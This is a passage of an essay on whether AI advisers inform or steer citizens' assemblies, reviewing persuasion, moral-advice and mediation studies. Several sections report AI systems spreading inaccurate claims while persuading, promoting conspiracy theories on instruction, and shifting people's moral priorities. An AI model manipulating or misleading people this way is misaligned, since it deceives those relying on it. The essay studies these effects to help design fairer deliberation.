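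Such an effect could come from good evidence, or from an unusually patient and friendly listener. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this by changing one feature at a time. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to persuade them, instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. Belief fell most where the AI relied on factual argument rather than rapport or storytelling. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment in which the effect disappeared when the AI had to persuade without counterevidence.

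Carla's mistake about the death toll is of this kind, and a chatbot would probably be good at correcting it. The test shows that people didn't need the conversation, but because an AI also wrote the single message, it doesn't show whether an equally good leaflet by a person would have worked. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* also reports that the dialogues didn't make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own.

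In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) used the same method in reverse. They instructed AI systems to argue for conspiracy theories, and people came to believe the theories more. Large changes of belief were more common when the AI was debunking, and a later correction could undo the increase in belief. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to mislead, and one model, GPT-5.2, nearly always refused to argue for the theories. These experiments give little reason to expect listeners to protect themselves from a misleading adviser, but the people who set up the adviser can do a lot to protect them.

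### Would a chatbot fear nuclear power?

People who get their facts about risk from an AI adviser may also pick up its opinions about risk. Nobody seems to have published a study in which language models rate hazards on the psychometric scales, so we don't know whether those opinions are closer to the experts' of 1979 or to the public's.

A researcher could easily test this by giving a model the 30 activities with the original instructions and checking whether its ratings followed annual deaths as closely as the experts' did, or only as loosely as the lay groups' did. But the model was presumably trained on Slovic's papers, so it might imitate either group depending on how the request was worded.

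The closest evidence is about other kinds of risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models about the danger from AI itself. Their average estimate was 10.2 per cent, and nine in ten models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, whereas human experts differ enormously. Loss of control over AI was the main cause given in 88 per cent of answers. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models scored cybersecurity scenarios. Their ratings rose and fell with those of human professionals but were lower overall. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) compares models with 100 people on choices such as how to invest. These choices measure willingness to take risks rather than judgments of how dangerous something is, such as pesticides.

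The agreement between models about AI risk could mislead people who consult them. Someone who asks three chatbots and gets an estimate of 10 per cent each time may think three independent advisers have confirmed the figure, when all three have probably learned from much the same text. By contrast, two toxicologists may give different answers, which at least shows the person asking that experts disagree.

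### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

An adviser that states only true facts still chooses which ones to state, and so influences which considerations people notice. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, suggests that the number of facts matters too. In its experiments, almost 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

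A model was most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. It then moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as it could. Framing the argument around the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction to persuade, and tailoring it to the listener's personal details added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

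Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but the settings that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

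Several of the same researchers compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

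| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best members of the public, from a tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it says.

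Listeners could hardly tell which of the AI's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relationship (a correlation of .05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given listener. People might also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, in which case the AI would be changing their minds without their using the information at all.

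The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Fading would matter less for a citizens' assembly, because it votes at the end of its last weekend, while the arguments are fresh.

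The AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

None of these experiments gave one group the AI's claims and another group the same claims from a different source. The 2025 study found conversation 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, while *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) found the two formats about equally persuasive. A conversation usually has room for more claims than a short message, so such comparisons don't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the amount of information.

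The AI systems were also instructed to argue for one side, which the assembly's advisers presumably would not be. Instructions to persuade had made no difference in the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, perhaps because those participants were researching a topic and could steer the conversation. Telling people about such instructions may help. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign was less persuasive when people knew its purpose was to persuade them. The same disclosure made no difference when the aim was to debunk conspiracy theories, possibly because people discount a campaigner's choice of arguments more readily than a specific fact that contradicts what they believed.

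### The uncle's laptop

An adviser's effect on how much weight people give to different considerations is harder to study, because arguments about what matters usually include new facts. Landes, Francis and Everett avoided this problem in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) by using everyday dilemmas in which people already knew the relevant facts. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online.

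The first experiment gave 189 people short advice, written by GPT-4o, in favor of either the selfish or the generous option. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that the same advice came from a philosopher with a doctorate, which isolates the effect of the AI label. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label apparently made no difference to how much they followed the advice.

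In the second experiment, 490 people first watched a chatbot give either useful or ridiculous advice on other problems. The ridiculous version, for example, recommended daily interpretive dance for a group project with lazy teammates. Both versions then gave the same advice on the dilemma, and people followed it to the same extent whichever version they had seen.

The third experiment came closest to separating influence from information. The chatbot told 663 people to take the selfish option and gave one of three justifications:

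- sensible reasons, such as the use one could make of an extra $100
- no reasons, only a neutral description of the dilemma
- absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply

The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish answer, and the one with sensible reasons did not move them significantly further. The one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from the selfish answer. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

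If that is right, an adviser can change a moral judgment without supplying any information. But nobody in the experiment reread the dilemma without a recommendation, so part of the 7 points may come from thinking about it twice. Sensible reasons might also have had a benefit too small for the study to detect. And people may defer quickly over a laptop but think harder about something that matters more to them.

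*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found the same pattern with the more serious, though hypothetical, question of whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people faced moral dilemmas after seeing answers that most people would think wrong. An AI that explained its answers swayed them about as much as a human majority did.

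Another result would be more worrying if it held up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to make their judgments stricter or more lenient, and four with a chatbot that had no such aim. The first chatbot shifted their judgments by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, a large effect, and the shifts had grown two weeks later. The effects of political persuasion usually fade, so this result needs a much larger replication. People's views on how severely to punish the acts didn't change, though one might have expected them to if their underlying values had changed.

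### Who writes the question?

There is little direct evidence about advisers that change how people frame a question for themselves. Wording affects AI advice, as it affected the influenza estimates. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which language models favored doing nothing over acting and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A town council might therefore get a "no" from such a model whether it asked about closing the plant or keeping it open.

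An AI mediator goes further by writing the statement that people then judge. The best-known one is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. One language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how much each member would endorse each draft, and the system picks one that should get wide support.
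4. The members criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 5,734 people in the UK, the AI's statements scored higher than human mediators' for clarity, informativeness and fairness. About 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's version, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which is a modest advantage. Both kinds of mediator worked from the members' own opinions, so the AI's advantage didn't come from adding more facts.

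*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided after these sessions than before. That may be because members read a fair account of what the others thought, which is close to what the Carnegie Mellon discussion groups did with school risks. It may also be because a well-written compromise is hard to object to. The paper adds that the first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. The software set this weighting, which some people would call fair and others would not.

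A more modest use of AI is to help people understand each other without changing what they conclude. The best example is *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), in which people who disagreed about politics talked online and an AI suggested more considerate ways to phrase some of their messages. They could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. The conversations went better and people became more willing to give opponents a fair hearing, but their views on policy did not change.

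Since 2024, researchers have questioned whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's argument that software built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of discussion. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. An assembly with AI advisers might therefore attract different members from one without them, unless people agreed to take part before the organisers told them which one they would join.

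*Habermolt* (2026) treats human attention as the main obstacle, since members still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Far more people could then take part, but if a representative changed its position after a good argument, the person it represents would not have heard that argument. Before counting the new position as that person's conclusion, the organisers would have to show them the argument and ask whether they agreed.

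## How should a gap between AI-assisted and unassisted conclusions be read?

The assembly with AI advisers voted two to one to let companies own resources in outer space permanently, while the assembly without them voted two to one against. The advisers might have taught the first assembly something important or only nudged it toward its conclusion. The nuclear dispute can help us tell these apart, but it differs from the assemblies in several ways.

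| | Experts and the public | Assisted and unassisted groups |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Differ in training, job, sex and income | Similar, if organisers assign them at random |
| Source of the extra knowledge | Years of study and work | A few hours with an adviser |
| Interests | Experts may work for the industry | Members' interests are alike, but the adviser's developer may have its own |
| Disagreement among advisers | Often public | Different AI models may share the same errors |
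| Reach | Each expert advises a limited number of people | A few models can advise almost everyone |
| A way to check who was right | Death counts, for some hazards | Records for the factual part, nothing similar for the moral part |

Random assignment is the biggest improvement. It makes traits such as age and education about equal on average across the two groups, so organisers don't need the matching that Rowe and Wright wanted from risk researchers. If the gap is too large to be chance, the AI adviser caused it, though not necessarily by informing people.

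But two assemblies are too few for this, because members spend three weekends talking to one another and one forceful speaker could sway a whole assembly. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* by using 391 groups of three.

The biggest loss is that we have no check on moral answers. Wright and colleagues could score both underwriters' and students' judgments about causes of death against the records. Records might also tell us how many asteroids a company can reach, but not what we owe later generations. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes answers to philosophical questions as "generally unverifiable".

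### Three chatbots, one mistake

Checking an answer with a second chatbot may help less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

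Suppose two models each get 80 per cent of such questions right. If their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3 per cent, of the questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that each is wrong on half the questions the other gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time (the only figure here that is a real finding). They then give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 per cent, of the questions, and an answer they agree on is wrong about 8 per cent of the time. Their agreement is still evidence that an answer is right, but it is about four times as likely to mislead as it would be if their errors were independent.

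People share errors too, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of .74 to .82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two people who gave every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, but this wouldn't show that they shared a bias.

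It is more informative to ask models and human experts the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compares their answers on the danger from AI. The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points among 1,321 human researchers but only 4.6 among the models. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did.

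Bartels found that voters' errors partly cancel out. But mistakes that thousands of voters pick up from the same few models would all push the result the same way. This second claim is an inference from studies of models, which did not measure effects on votes.

### Did both groups answer the same question?

Fischhoff suggested that experts and lay people may disagree about "risk" because they mean different things by the word. The assemblies could have a similar misunderstanding. Members without AI might have asked whether it is fair for a company to own an asteroid forever, while assisted members might have asked whether anyone would pay to mine one without permanent ownership. A person could consistently believe that permanent ownership is unfair and that nobody would invest without it, so the two votes wouldn't show that either group had made a mistake.

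To find out, organisers could ask every member to write down what they think will happen if the proposal fails. They could also put more options on the ballot, such as a 50-year licence. If most people in both assemblies chose the licence, the original gap would have come largely from the wording.

### Was the objection answered or dropped?

Suppose the unassisted assembly's main objection was that permanent ownership is unfair to later generations. The other assembly might have voted two to one after discussing this objection and finding a reply, such as a mining tax that pays into a fund for those generations. It might also have reached the same vote without anyone mentioning later generations in three weekends, because the advisers kept talking about investment.

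Members' own explanations help somewhat. In their persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to explain their view in writing before talking to the AI, and to give a reason for any change afterwards. Organisers could do the same and look for objections that appear only in the first set of answers. But people are not always right about their own reasons, so a better test might be to ask the assisted members to state the other assembly's objection fairly and reply to it. Members who can't do this probably haven't answered the objection.

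People can also give a consideration less weight without dropping it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told not to recommend anything or promote any values. The others read a fixed set of considerations that the same three models had helped to write.

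Compared with the readers, people who had talked to any of the three chatbots gave more weight to personal goals, such as success, relative to obligations to others. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the researchers' scale. It had almost disappeared by the next task, which people did without AI, so one conversation doesn't seem to change anyone's values for long. But an assembly would probably vote before the shift had faded.

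Rahman and colleagues can't say which set of priorities was better. The readers also didn't see exactly what came up in each conversation, so the chatbots may have raised other points that deserved more weight. Still, this is the published experiment closest to the assemblies' situation, and it suggests that an adviser can shift people's priorities without recommending anything.

### Which facts changed, and were they true?

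Facts are the easiest part to check because the organisers can keep transcripts. They can list the claims that members say changed their minds, have people outside the project check those claims, tell the members about any errors, and ask them to vote again. If the majority disappears, it depended on the errors.

Verifying the advisers' claims won't show which facts they left out. To find these omissions, the organisers could ask the unassisted members what they would have wanted to know before voting, and check whether the advisers mentioned it. An adviser that gives accurate figures on mining profits but none on who would receive them has answered only part of what the public might ask.

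### Sixty, fifty and thirty-five

The remaining question is whether people would have reached the same conclusion with a different adviser, or with a plain information sheet and no adviser. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to three conditions and ask whether they favour a policy, Option A. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Favour Option A |
|---|---|
| No help | 60% |
| Information sheet | 50% |
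| AI adviser | 35% |

The gap between the first and last groups is 25 points. The sheet alone reproduces 10 of them, which leaves 15 to explain.

Some of the 15 could be luck. With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is nearly 14 points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 29. With 1,000 people in each group, the range narrows to between about 11 and 19. (These calculations assume that people answer separately, without influencing one another.)

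If the 15 points are real, one possible explanation is steering, meaning influence that doesn't work by giving people good reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments to reach beliefs they authentically endorse. The explanation could also be innocent. People may have skimmed the sheet, or misunderstood a table that the adviser could explain. In the California experiment, voters with a chatbot were better than readers at finding details deeper in the same guide. The adviser may also have answered a question that the sheet's writers hadn't thought of.

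Discussion between people can produce a similar remainder without any AI. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, gives them balanced materials and time to discuss an issue, and surveys them again. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* describes an experiment that separated the effect of the discussion from that of the materials. Discussion, rather than the briefing materials, caused most of the change in opinion on sharing tax revenue. It seems to have had a smaller effect on opinions about an airport expansion, which people had already talked about a good deal. Few people would conclude from these results that the participants had manipulated one another.

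Crediting the 15 points to better reasoning would be just as hasty. Landes and colleagues found that people moved towards a chatbot's recommendation about as much when it gave no reasons as when it gave sensible ones. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) tested two AI systems with opposite moral outlooks. People who talked to the one that stressed duties shifted towards judging by duties by about 0.8 standard deviations, while those who talked to the utilitarian one, which stressed the best overall outcome, became more utilitarian by about 0.7. The two systems can't both have led people to the right answer, at least where duty and outcome conflict, so a large change of mind is not evidence of a good argument.

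The 15 points are also a net figure. The adviser's facts might have moved people 20 points and its emphasis moved them back 5. The sheet's 10 points aren't necessarily an improvement either, because somebody chose what to put on it.

### More groups

Each of these extra groups would rule out some explanations.

| What the extra group does | If about 35% favour Option A | If about 50% do |
|---|---|---|
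| Reads a sheet with every claim the adviser made | The claims probably caused the shift | The conversation itself mattered |
| Talks to a person who makes the same claims | Talking to a person works as well | Something about the AI mattered |
| Talks to an AI with a different moral outlook | The shift doesn't depend on that outlook | The adviser's values probably mattered |
| Talks to an AI that only asks questions | People can get there by thinking it through | They needed the adviser's facts or opinions |

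Researchers often leave out the most important comparison group, people who get the same kind of input from a person instead of an AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of people reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after an AI argued against it. No group heard counterarguments from a person, so the researchers were right to be cautious about attributing the change specifically to AI.

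Li and colleagues tested AI help that consisted only of questions. Before a group discussion of a policy such as police use of facial recognition, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked neutral questions about their views. Others answered similar written questions alone or watched an unrelated video. By the end, people's views had moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale with the chatbot, 0.76 with the written questions and 0.79 with the video.

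The average direction of the change did not differ between conditions either. The conditions differed mainly in timing. Chatbot users changed their minds more before the discussion, and people who had watched the video changed more during it. Li and colleagues accept that a shift after talking to an AI could reflect either careful thought or steering, but they take the equal totals as a sign that their chatbot did not systematically steer people. That seems reasonable, though they designed the chatbot to be neutral, and an ordinary one might behave differently.

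Another approach is to compare the AI's effect with that of a process people already trust. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six AI models, either about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered or, as a control, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the policy conversations, unlike the travel ones, tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. The six models had nearly the same influence on opinion, so replacing one commercial model with another may be a weak test.

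The effects of the AI conversations only partly matched those of the deliberative polls. The spread of opinions narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the AI conversations, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that the same shift can have different causes, and that an AI whose effect differs from a poll's might be the better influence.

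Finally, the researchers could show the assisted group what its adviser had emphasised and left out, along with the best arguments from unassisted people, and ask again. If support for Option A stayed at 35 per cent, steering would be a less plausible explanation. If it rose to 50, the 15-point difference would look much weaker as evidence against Option A. Even if support stayed at 35, that wouldn't prove Option A is wrong, since people can sincerely endorse a mistake.

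### For a presumption

Lay people's errors in judging risk are the best published evidence for asking people who didn't use AI to justify their conclusions. *Operational Research* (2023), a broad review, counts these errors among the main lessons of risk research. Conversations with AI have also corrected some false beliefs that people held firmly. According to Althaus's *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, political knowledge is unevenly distributed, so opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society. An AI adviser that anyone could use might reduce that problem.

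Other writers credit AI with moral judgment as well as factual knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that current systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". It suggests asking a good model about moral problems to see this, which is worth doing but doesn't test whether the answers are right. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a handover to AI, which would go well beyond a presumption.

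Two further arguments are inferences from the risk debate. First, random assignment removes the best excuse for ignoring a better-informed group, which is that its members were different to begin with. Second, people without an AI adviser have also been influenced by newspapers, relatives and politicians, often with less chance to ask questions. If influence counts against the assisted group's conclusions, it has to count against the unassisted group's as well.

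### Against a presumption

The experts of 1979 were well informed, but their ratings of risk followed annual deaths almost exactly. If Slovic is right that the public was also weighing other legitimate concerns, knowing more about death tolls would not have made the experts better judges of those concerns. An AI adviser's analysis could be similarly narrow. For example, it might give complete information about the costs and benefits of mining asteroids but treat consent as a detail. Its users would become more confident about the part of the question it covered.

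Slovic's interpretation of how the public judges risk is published, though disputed, but applying it to AI advisers is an inference. Rahman and colleagues provide a little support for that inference, since all three of their chatbots moved people towards personal goals. But a chatbot can list far more considerations than the average person would think of. If AI advisers do judge by a narrow measure, the narrowness is probably in how much weight they give each consideration, which is harder to notice than an omission.

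A second argument is that experts often judge probabilities poorly without good data or feedback, as Wright and colleagues found. Nobody gets feedback on judgments about the rights of later generations. By analogy, which is again an inference, a good record on factual questions should not make us quick to trust an adviser's moral judgment.

Forethought is more hopeful, and its article gives perhaps 60 per cent odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. It does not specify when. Even if such a system existed, we would still need a reason to think a particular adviser was one.

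Landes and colleagues describe a further objection, which applies even if the adviser is right. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with believing that an act is immoral solely on someone else's word. A person who does this doesn't understand the reasons and can't offer them to others. If the members of an assembly simply deferred, each vote would only repeat the adviser's conclusion, so we would learn very little from the size of the majority.

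In the example of Option A, the record of lay errors supports a presumption in favour of the 10-point shift after people read the sheet, provided the sheet's facts were true and fairly chosen. It offers much less support for the other 15 points, because the best-documented lay errors concern how often things happen rather than how much they matter. If the extra comparisons traced those 15 points to accurate facts missing from the sheet, the presumption should cover them too. Without such evidence, the people who moved the last 15 points owe an explanation as much as those who did not move.
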